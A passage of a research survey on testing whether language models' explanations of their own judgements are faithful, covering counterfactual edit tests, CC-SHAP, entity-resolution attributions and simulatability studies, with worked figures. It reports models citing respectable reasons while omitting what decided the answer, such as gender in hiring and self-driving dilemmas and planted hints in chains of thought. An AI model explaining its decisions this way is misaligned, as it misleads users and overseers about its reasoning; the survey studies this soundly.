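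In seven of the eight combinations of judge, subject and model being judged, explanations supported the verdict more often when the judge wrote them afterwards. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it also produced the most accurate verdicts in five of the eight, measured against the majority view of three stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a mistaken explanation can lead a weaker judge to the wrong verdict, which is another reason to doubt that explaining first always helps.

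Zhang and colleagues found that the explanation fitted the verdict better when the verdict came first. If a good fit meant that the explanation had produced the verdict, we would expect the opposite, because an explanation can only influence a verdict that comes after it. A judge that has already given its verdict can choose reasons to match, whereas one that explains first may write down points on bothsides, or overlook something, and then give a verdict that its explanation doesn't quite justify. Explanations therefore do better on this check when they are given in the order that leaves more room for rationalisation.

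The auditor's instructions allow this too. To support a verdict of "false", an explanation needs to identify only one requirement that the answer failed to meet. In another part of the study, the judges gave scores from 0 to 10, and the auditor accepted any score that reasonably summarised the explanation. Explanations still fitted these scores less often than true-or-false verdicts in seven of the eight combinations, perhaps because a number can be wrong by degrees. These rules are sensible for judging whether an explanation and a score agree, but they don't test whether the stated reasons affected the score.

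Suppose a model's ratings depended mostly on habitat, but its explanations always cited biology. It might rate a dolphin and a sea lion at 80 because "both are mammals", a dolphin and a cow at 35 because "they belong to different orders of mammals", and a dolphin and a shark at 65 because "both are large vertebrates with fins". An auditor who read these explanations one at a time would probably accept all three. The auditor would notice the problem only by comparing the ratings, since the shark scored 30 points higher than the cow, which is hard to explain if biology mattered so much.

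## Experiments that change the input and check what the explanation mentions

Comparing ratings can reveal that an explanation is inconsistent, but only an experiment can show that a particular detail changed a judgement. The researcher asks the model again with a counterfactual input in which only that detail differs. A faithful explanation should mention the detail if the judgement changes, and should not give it as a reason if the judgement stays the same.

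In an example from Matton, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants with different strengths for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or character in 85 per cent of trials and age in 62 per cent, but never gender. When only the genders were swapped, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. One explanation cited her greater life and work experience. Again, none of the explanations mentioned gender, though any one of them would look reasonable by itself.

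### From planted hints to inserted words

Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 answer multiple-choice questions with a chain of thought, and biased the prompt, for example by suggesting an answer or by making (A) the right answer to every example question. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the chains of thought hardly ever mentioned them. Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise a pattern such as (A) always being right, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. Even in that case, the explanation still misleads readers about why the model gave its answer.

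In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues trained T5-base, a small model, on human-written explanations and tested the post-hoc explanations it produced. In one test, a helper model inserted words into a question, and an explanation failed if it didn't mention inserted words that changed the answer. In another, the researchers turned the reasons in an explanation into a new question and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Up to 14 per cent of explanations failed this test on one set of sentence pairs and up to 40 per cent on another. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap to the different rules for building the new questions.

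Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation can always pass the insertion test by repeating the whole question, even though this doesn't show what mattered. The test also treats influence as all or nothing. An edit that moves an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent counts as influential, while one that moves it from 1 to 49 per cent does not.

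They therefore measured how far the probabilities moved, and correlated this with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. In one case, Llama 2 70B was given a sentence saying that four horses were pulling a carriage, and judged whether it followed that the horses were scrawny. It gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0 per cent and "contradiction" 23.6 per cent. When "joyous" was inserted before "horses", these became 4.9 and 94.4 per cent. The shift is half the sum of the changes, (70.1 + 70.8) ÷ 2, or about 70 percentage points. The new explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", at least mentions the inserted word.

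The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining.

| Task | Influential words left out | Correlation of influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Common-sense questions with five options | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which of two sentences defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The explanations of the common-sense questions have the lowest correlation of the three. They repeat large parts of the question, so they tend to mention an inserted word whether or not it mattered. This also makes them look the most faithful if only omissions are counted.

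### Calculating phi

Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore used a simpler measure, the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts. Here the facts are whether an edit changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits, with these invented results:

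| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Did not change it | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

To get phi, the researcher multiplies the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

phi = (20 × 50 − 20 × 10) ÷ √(40 × 60 × 30 × 70) = 800 ÷ 2,245 ≈ 0.36

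A phi of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every influential edit and no others, and a phi of 0 would mean that mentions were unrelated to influence. Here the explanations mention half of the influential edits and a sixth of the rest, so they are informative but leave out a lot.

Phi also depends on how many of the edits change the answer. Suppose only 20 of 620 edits do, and the explanations still mention half of those (10) and a sixth of the rest (100). Phi falls to about 0.15, although the model is as likely as before to mention an edit of either kind. This is a practical problem because random edits rarely change the answer. For Qwen 2.5 72B, only 1.4 per cent of the words inserted into one set of questions did so. When influential edits are this rare, phi mostly penalises unnecessary mentions, so concise explanations score better than comprehensive ones from the same model.

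To address this, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of five different lengths and measured how well mentions in the explanations separated influential edits from the others, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. They tested 75 models from 13 families on the three tasks in the earlier table. Larger and more accurate models did better on this measure and on phi.

That is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation could be right without drawing on the computation behind the answer. If a common-sense question has one natural solution, a capable model will probably use it, and a model trained to give human-sounding reasons will probably cite it. Nisbett and Wilson explained people's accurate reports about intelligence in much the same way.

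### Changing concepts instead of words

Matton's method changes the kind of detail that explanations usually cite, rather than a stray adjective that few people would expect an explanation to discuss. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the applicants' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept removed or, in questions about social bias, swapped between the people. Each model answered every version 50 times, with a chain of thought. Matton measured a concept's effect by how much the distribution of answers changed, and compared this with the share of explanations that implied the concept had mattered. The score is the correlation between the two, estimated with a statistical model that pools related concepts across questions.

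| Model | Social-bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the weakest model, has the highest scores, but this is only weak evidence against the finding that more capable models explain themselves more faithfully. There were only 30 questions of each kind, and the intervals overlap so much that the order of the models means little. The social-bias questions were also designed to elicit respectable reasons for biased answers, so a plausible explanation was less likely to be faithful.

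The individual cases are more useful than the scores. One question described two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man checking the oven temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, and the GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. But when the question omitted the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, though his behaviour was just as ambiguous. The information about wealth had evidently made them cautious, probably because of safety training, but their explanations didn't mention this effect.

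In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

### Using the test on ratings

All of these experiments tested choices between answers, so applying the method to similarity ratings extends it. Researchers can measure influence by how much the rating changes, without needing an answer to flip, much as Siegel and colleagues used the shift in probabilities.

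These experiments need a question that contains details to edit, and "How similar are a dolphin and a sea lion?" has none. A researcher could instead describe two unnamed animals in a few sentences each, change one detail at a time, and collect several ratings and explanations for each version.

| Detail changed | Change in average rating | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat | 30 | 40% |
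| Class | 12 | 90% |
| Diet | 6 | 50% |
| Size | 2 | 20% |
| Colour | 0 | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.38. The explanations rightly leave out colour and seldom mention size, but they cite class more than twice as often as habitat, which had the larger effect. The table shows this pattern more clearly than the correlation does. A change of 2 points is meaningful only if it exceeds the variation from repeating or rewording the same question.

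The researcher would have to decide which explanations to check. Atanasova and colleagues read only those written for the edited question, and Matton objects that these may not reflect how the model explains the original. It seems safer to count mentions in the explanations for both questions, as Matton does. If the model gives ratings, the researcher can also check the direction of the effect. For example, an explanation that cites a shared habitat as a similarity is wrong if the shared habitat lowered the rating.

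### Deciding whether two records match

The task closest to similarity judgement in this line of research is entity resolution, deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. Peeters and colleagues had GPT-4 state how important each attribute was to such decisions, but did not check whether changing an attribute had the stated effect. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, ran that kind of check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B.

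The models answered "yes" or "no" for pairs of records from ten datasets, including cameras, beers, restaurants and fictional books. With each answer, they gave an importance score for every attribute, such as a product's model name or price, or for every word. They also proposed a changed pair of records that would reverse the answer. Because these explanations are numbers and edited records, the results may not apply to explanations written in ordinary sentences. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for a chain of thought, and one that included ten worked examples with explanations.

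To test the scores, the researchers removed the attributes that a model had ranked highest, starting with the top 10 per cent and going up to 90 per cent, and measured the accuracy of its matches each time. If the model relied on those attributes, accuracy should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The researchers ran the same test on feature attributions, which are importance scores calculated by altering the records many times and recording how the model's answers change. LEMON and CERTA are two programs that calculate them.

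| Model | Model's own scores (range over prompts) | LEMON | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18–0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The calculated attributions did better for every model and prompt, on both single words and whole attributes. They had a built-in advantage, since the programs find important attributes by altering records and checking how the answers change, and the test scores them in nearly the same way. The measure is also imperfect because it tracks accuracy, not whether the model's answer changed. If an attribute led the model to a wrong answer, removing it could make the answer correct, and the model would get no credit for having named that attribute.

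This flaw probably doesn't explain one of the more worrying results. Claude's own scores were much less faithful for wrong answers than for right ones, by 0.47 with the plain prompt and 0.48 with the chain-of-thought prompt on the same measure. The calculated attributions and the other two models' scores showed almost no such difference. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude's gap shrank to 0.09.

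A model's ranking of the attributes also changed with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none, agreement between rankings under different prompts averaged only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude and 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5. Some of this variation may be genuine, because a model that writes a chain of thought first may rely on different attributes. The inconsistency within each model's scores is harder to defend. When the researchers ranked attributes by the average score a model gave to the words in each one, the result was nearly unrelated to the ranking based on the model's scores for whole attributes. In a preprint, Teofili and colleagues add that the models gave largely inconsistent answers when asked how they had worked out their scores.

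The models' scores were still useful for choosing which features to test. Teofili and colleagues combined the top-ranked features from the three prompts and had CERTA alter only those. The resulting attributions were almost as good as CERTA's own, at 0.03 to 0.06, and took far fewer calls to the model. For whole attributes, this is weak evidence that the scores were informative, because the method kept at least half of the attributes. The evidence is stronger for single words, because the results were about as good even though the search started from only five words, including in datasets where the average record had around 200. A researcher with a limited budget could use explanations of similarity ratings in the same way, by first testing the factors they cite most often.

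### Naming a change that would alter the answer

A model that can report what its judgement depends on should be able to name a change that would reverse that judgement. For example, if a model has judged that a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are different cameras, it might propose changing "D850" to "D750". Researchers can easily check the answer by making the change and asking the model again.

When Teofili and colleagues applied the word changes that the models had proposed, the answer reversed in 73 to 78 per cent of cases for ChatGPT-5, 75 to 78 per cent for Claude and 62 to 71 per cent for Llama, depending on the prompt. Changes found by MINUN, a program that searches for short edits, reversed the answer in 81 to 90 per cent of cases. Those found by CERTA reversed it in 100 per cent, but only because CERTA searches until the answer changes.

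The success rate was three in four, but the task is fairly easy. Making two records identical will nearly always turn "no" into "yes", and the success rate does not penalise a model for changing more than it needed to. Anyone who understands cameras could also propose the change from "D850" to "D750". Without a comparison with such a person, the result is no evidence of privileged access. Llama's success rate with the plain prompt was 19 per cent on an artificial dataset with 105 attributes per record, where a good change is harder to guess.

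Earlier studies of text classification had found similar limits. In *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked models to rewrite a text so that their own classification of it would change, to list the important words, or to blank them out. The most faithful kind of explanation differed by model. For judging sentiment, it was the rewritten text for Llama 2, the list of words for Mistral and the blanked-out text for Falcon 40B. Siegel and colleagues point out that the listing and blanking tests did not limit the number of words, so a model could do well by choosing nearly all of them. Randl and colleagues (2025) found that the changes models proposed did not always alter the classification, and suggested generating several candidates and keeping those that worked. The reliability of explanations selected this way comes mostly from the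 testing rather than from the model that wrote them.

### What an edit can miss

Many of the edits in these experiments produce strange sentences, and a model's reaction to a strange sentence may be poor evidence of how it handles ordinary ones. Siegel and colleagues' insertions included "a takeout person" in front of a brick wall and "a callous person" playing guitar at a birthday party. In 2024 they kept the 20 per cent that a language model judged most natural. By 2025 they had concluded that many of those were still highly unnatural, and they kept only 5 per cent.

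An inserted word can also change a model's answer indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gives to other words. Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and judged whether it followed that the man was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed its answer from "neutral" (99.8 per cent) to "entailment" (93.8 per cent). It explained the new answer by saying that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues call this explanation unfaithful because it omits the word that changed the answer. But perhaps "greyish" only led the model to give more weight to the sweeping, in which case the explanation is incomplete but gives a real reason.

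The opposite error occurs when two details are each enough to produce the judgement. If a description says that an animal feeds its young on milk and also calls it a mammal, removing either statement alone may leave the similarity rating unchanged. The test would then count both as irrelevant and penalize an explanation for citing them. The researcher would have to remove both together to detect their effect. Matton's method has trouble with related concepts for a similar reason.

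Counting mentions also causes errors. Siegel and colleagues' software searches for the inserted word or another form of it, so it misses synonyms. It also counts "the colour is irrelevant" as a mention of colour. The researchers tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this could introduce other errors.

Even with perfect counting, no explanation can list every influence, because explanations are simplified by nature, as Sun puts it. Omitting a small influence should therefore count for less than omitting a large one, which is a good reason to measure the size of each influence. But the need to simplify does not excuse leaving gender out of the nursing explanations, because gender decided which applicant the model usually preferred.

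### Comparing contributions to the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. They propose an alternative called CC-SHAP that needs no specially written edits. It calculates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. They reason that an explanation can be faithful only if it draws on the input in roughly the same way as the answer did.

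The contributions are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Suppose a model gives the rating "80" a probability of 0.1 when both animals' names are hidden, 0.2 when only "dolphin" is shown, 0.3 when only "sea lion" is shown, and 0.8 when both are shown. "Dolphin" adds 0.1 if it is revealed first (0.2 − 0.1) and 0.5 if it is revealed second (0.8 − 0.3), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The value for "sea lion" is 0.4 by the same method. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8. An input of 20 tokens has more than a million possible subsets, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a small random sample of them.

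Across eleven open models and five tasks, CC-SHAP and the earlier tests gave different results for the same models and data, which is a problem for treating any single test as a measure of faithfulness. CC-SHAP agreed most with the insertion test. Models trained for conversation were more self-consistent than their base versions, but the data were inconclusive on whether model size affects self-consistency.

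CC-SHAP gives a finer measurement than a pass or a fail, and software can calculate it without interpreting the explanation. But it works by hiding parts of the input and observing the output, so the objection about unnatural inputs also applies to it, and it isn't much closer to the model's internal steps. Parcalabescu and Frank call it only a small step towards measuring faithfulness.

It also seems poorly suited to similarity ratings. In a question about a dolphin and a sea lion, the two names would contribute most to almost any rating and almost any explanation. The explanations "both are mammals" and "both live in the sea" could therefore score about the same, whichever property influenced the rating.

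Siegel and colleagues defend the simpler tests in the 2024 paper because an edit that changes the output shows that the model depends on the edited detail in that context. They add that methods for examining a model's internals can also be misleading.

### The case against current tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further in their July 2026 position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, concluding that existing tests are unsuitable for language models' explanations. They base this on their objections about varying outputs, sensitivity to commas and reliance on training. They add that altered inputs may lead a model to refuse, or may contain patterns typical of machine-written text that it can exploit.

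Repeated runs, such as Matton's 50 answers to each version, largely deal with variation in the outputs. Trivial edits can serve as a control, much as rewording does for ratings. If a comma reliably changes an answer, that shows the model is sensitive to commas, not that the test is faulty.

Reliance on learned knowledge is a more serious objection. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that it can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness, because an explanation that credits certain words in a review is wrong if the prediction stays the same without them. However, a researcher can't delete what a model knows about two named animals. Describing animals without naming them avoids this problem but asks a somewhat different question, so a good score on described animals would be weak support for the model's explanations of how it rates named ones.

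The paper recommends paying more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. A doctor, for example, could treat a model's reasons as arguments for and against a diagnosis and judge them on their merits. This is sensible when the reader can check the arguments, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know why the model gave a rating of 80. Herrewijnen and colleagues also don't propose replacing faithfulness with usefulness. They write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so someone still has to test for faithfulness. Their objections support repeated runs, control edits and modest conclusions more than they support giving up on changing the input.

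## Tests of whether an explanation helps predict other judgements

Researchers can change the input to check whether an explanation mentions the details that affected the model's judgement. They can also test whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's judgements on related inputs. If it states the model's criteria, the reader should predict better with it than without it.

Suppose a model rates the similarity of a dolphin and a sea lion at 80, "chiefly because both are mammals." A reader who knows only this rating and explanation would guess that the model rated a dolphin as more similar to a cow than to a shark. In the invented ratings used earlier, the shark scored 65 and the cow 35, so the explanation would mislead the reader.

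An explanation can help a reader predict a model's judgements even if the criteria it describes are bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a silly rule, but if the explanation were accurate, a reader could predict exactly which requests the model would refuse, including harmless ones.

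### Explanations that give away the answer

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues applied this test to explanations written in ordinary sentences. They trained versions of T5-Base, a small model, to answer common-sense questions or judge how two sentences were related, and to explain each answer. They then used another T5 model to predict each answer from the question and the explanation.

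A reader can predict a model's answer from its explanation without learning anything about the model's reasons. Sometimes the question makes the answer obvious, so Hase and colleagues subtracted the accuracy that the predicting model achieved when it saw only the question. Sometimes the explanation just restates the answer. When asked what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, one model chose "exhaustion" and explained that "you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can tell which answer the model chose, but not why it preferred "exhaustion" to "passing out", another option.

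Even explanations written by people usually reveal the answer. With no other input, the predicting model could infer the answer from about 85 per cent of the explanations for the common-sense questions and 97 per cent of those for the sentence pairs.

Hase and colleagues therefore calculated the improvement separately for explanations that gave away the answer and those that didn't, then averaged the two results. Suppose 90 explanations give the answer away and raise accuracy by 30 percentage points, while 10 don't and lower it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a gain of 26 points, but the adjusted score is only (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10. Even on the adjusted score, models that wrote explanations to fit a given answer did better than models that explained without being given one, so skill at rationalising seems to help on this test.

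Asking the reader to predict the answer to a different question largely avoids the problem, because the reader already knows the model's first answer and an explanation that only restates it adds nothing. Chen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024). But the second question can be too remote from the first. In one of their examples, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, with the explanation that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The reader then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which there was no reason to include in the first explanation.

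### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues point out that Chen's study measured only how well readers predicted with an explanation, not how much the explanation helped. Their own experiments, in January 2026, measured both. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon resign, or whom a self-driving car should hit. In some cases the models gave the explanation before the answer, so not all the explanations were post-hoc.

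For six of the seven subjects, the original and follow-up questions came from pairs of records in existing datasets. The records in each pair differed in at most two details. Using existing records kept the combinations of details realistic. When the researchers tried Matton's method of changing one concept at a time, it produced a description of a cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40. The seventh subject, dilemmas about self-driving cars, had no such records, so software generated the dilemmas and varied the number of each kind of person. There were 1,000 pairs of questions for each subject.

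Five models, called predictors, guessed how the tested model would answer each follow-up question. They were gpt-oss-20b and four of the 18 tested models: Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each predictor saw the original question and answer, and guessed once with the explanation and once without it.

The researchers' measure, normalized simulatability gain, divides the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

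gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, predictors make 21 mistakes per 100 guesses instead of 30. The gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations removed 30 per cent of the mistakes. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative gain means that they made it less accurate.

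Explanations helped for all 18 models on average, with gains from 11 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of the models, and its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
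| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but the most capable ones did not do best. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, while the commercial models showed no clear trend. Letting GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little difference.

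The subject mattered more. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. The explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions about the dilemmas worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4 per cent on the dilemmas but 33.7 per cent overall. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B's gain was 9.4 per cent and Gemma 3 27B's was 2.9 per cent. A good overall score is therefore weak support for a model's explanations of, for example, how similar two moral offences are.

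Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible gain by having two models answer the follow-up questions many times and assuming a predictor that always chose each model's most common answer. This predictor would have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual gains were about 35 per cent. Inconsistency therefore accounts for some of the shortfall, but most of it must come from the explanations or from how the predictors used them.

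### When an explanation misleads every predictor

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices killed the men, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

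Here the follow-up answer contradicts the stated principle. Each model answered each question only once, so the contradiction could be due to chance, but that seems less likely when two models from different companies behave the same way.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8 to 15.1 per cent across models. The term is slightly too strong, because the calculation doesn't account for whether the predictors would have been right without the explanation. Some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake the predictors would have made anyway.

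The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the details most relevant to the task. The dilemma might suggest that models mainly misreport their use of sensitive characteristics, but the other subjects don't support this. In the income questions, changing a person's sex, race or age didn't make a highly misleading explanation more likely. In the cancer questions, the detail with the largest effect was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. When it changed, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading as when it stayed the same.

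The models' stated confidence is a partial guide to how much their explanations help. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the tested model expressed high confidence in its answer, 10.2 points at medium confidence and 4.5 points at low confidence. But the models reported low confidence in only about 2 per cent of cases, so a reader who distrusted only those explanations would still accept most of the bad ones.

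### Swapping in another model's explanation

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it, since any sensible account of the same answer might help as much. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the original question.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference in points |
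|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation helped more than another model's in every family, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But another model's explanation provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. Using the model's own explanation instead added only about one correct guess per 100, and about half that for Gemma.

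One case shows where this advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude's mainly cited her low salary and junior position for her age and degree. In the follow-up question, she had more education and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's follow-up answer when they read that model's explanation, and got it wrong when they read the other's.

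The researchers see the overall difference as evidence of privileged access. Some of the difference might come from the hidden reasoning that many of these models write before they answer, and which they could draw on when explaining. But the Gemma models write no hidden reasoning and still had a small advantage. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues also suggest that models may have learned about their own habits during training. That would still be a kind of self-knowledge, but an explanation based on it would describe what the model usually does, not how it reached a particular judgement.

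A bigger problem with treating this as a test of privileged access is that the other model was explaining its own answer and had seen nothing of how the tested model behaved elsewhere. An outsider who had seen GPT-5.2's predictions for 20 other employees could have noticed how much they depended on time at the company. The swap shows that explanations contain some information specific to the model. To show that outsiders lack this information, researchers would have to compare the explanations with those of an observer who had studied the model's judgements. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison with models trained to predict themselves or each other, and found no sign of privileged access.

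It also isn't clear why the other models' explanations helped so much. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted a change too often. When the tested model had given the same answer to both questions, they predicted a different one 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a useful correction, but any text that argues for the original answer might make a predictor more likely to predict that answer again. A simple control would be to tell the predictors how often answers change and measure how much of the gain from explanations remains.

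### People as readers

People seem to gain much less from explanations than these results suggest. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. With explanations, accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

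Readers made their predictions with the explanations in a second phase, so practice or a second look may account for some of their extra confidence. It is still worrying that they became much surer of their predictions while hardly improving them.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one explanation about school lunches described a programme for eligible students, from which a participant could infer that few students have a guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained persuasive details that didn't settle the follow-up question. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant expected the model to call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

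When language models made the predictions, explanations appeared to help far more. Across the explanations of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two predictors and 31 for the weaker one. These figures probably overstate how much the predictors learned, because the predictors could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker one was right only 40.5 per cent of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, and explanations may have encouraged it to guess more often. The language model was a poor substitute for human readers, agreeing with their predictions only about 60 per cent of the time on the questions both answered.

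In Hong and Roth's study, predictors tended to repeat the original answer too often. Explanations usually made them less likely to do so, especially when that answer had been wrong. This counts against the idea that explanations only make readers expect the same answer again.

### Comparing explanations with feature attributions

A reader could also use a feature attribution to predict a model's answers. In June, Hong and Roth (2026) compared feature attributions with free-text explanations in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions on the same passage. For some predictions, GPT-5 mini received the model's chain of thought or post-hoc explanation. For others, it received a sentence identifying the part of the passage that had influenced the answer most, according to calculated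 scores. The table gives the rise in the percentage of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| What the predictor read | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

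The post-hoc explanations did much worse than the chains of thought or the most influential sentence. This conflicts with Mayne and colleagues' finding that Qwen 3's explanations were more useful than its chains of thought, which were over five times as long. Hong and Roth's own January study found almost no difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

The choice of follow-up questions may be responsible. Hong and Roth picked them at random from those about the same passage, so the reasons for one answer were often of little relevance to the next. A chain of thought can still help if it covers the relevant part of the passage. In their example of a successful prediction, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included a remark that the passage didn't mention such an office, which made it easy to predict that the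 model would call the question unanswerable. Llama's chain of thought also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini used it to predict the other two models' answers, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own. About three-quarters of the gain was therefore not specific to Llama.

The poor result for the reworded text is also odd, because GPT-4o mini received evidence chosen by the same calculation. Hong and Roth reasonably conclude that fluent writing does not make an explanation useful. But rewording may also have removed the exact phrases that GPT-5 mini needed to match an answer word for word.

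The large gains in this study probably wouldn't carry over to similarity ratings of two named animals, because those ratings aren't based on a passage. The post-hoc explanations are closer to what a researcher would collect with a rating, and they helped only a little.

### Whether the explanation contains enough information

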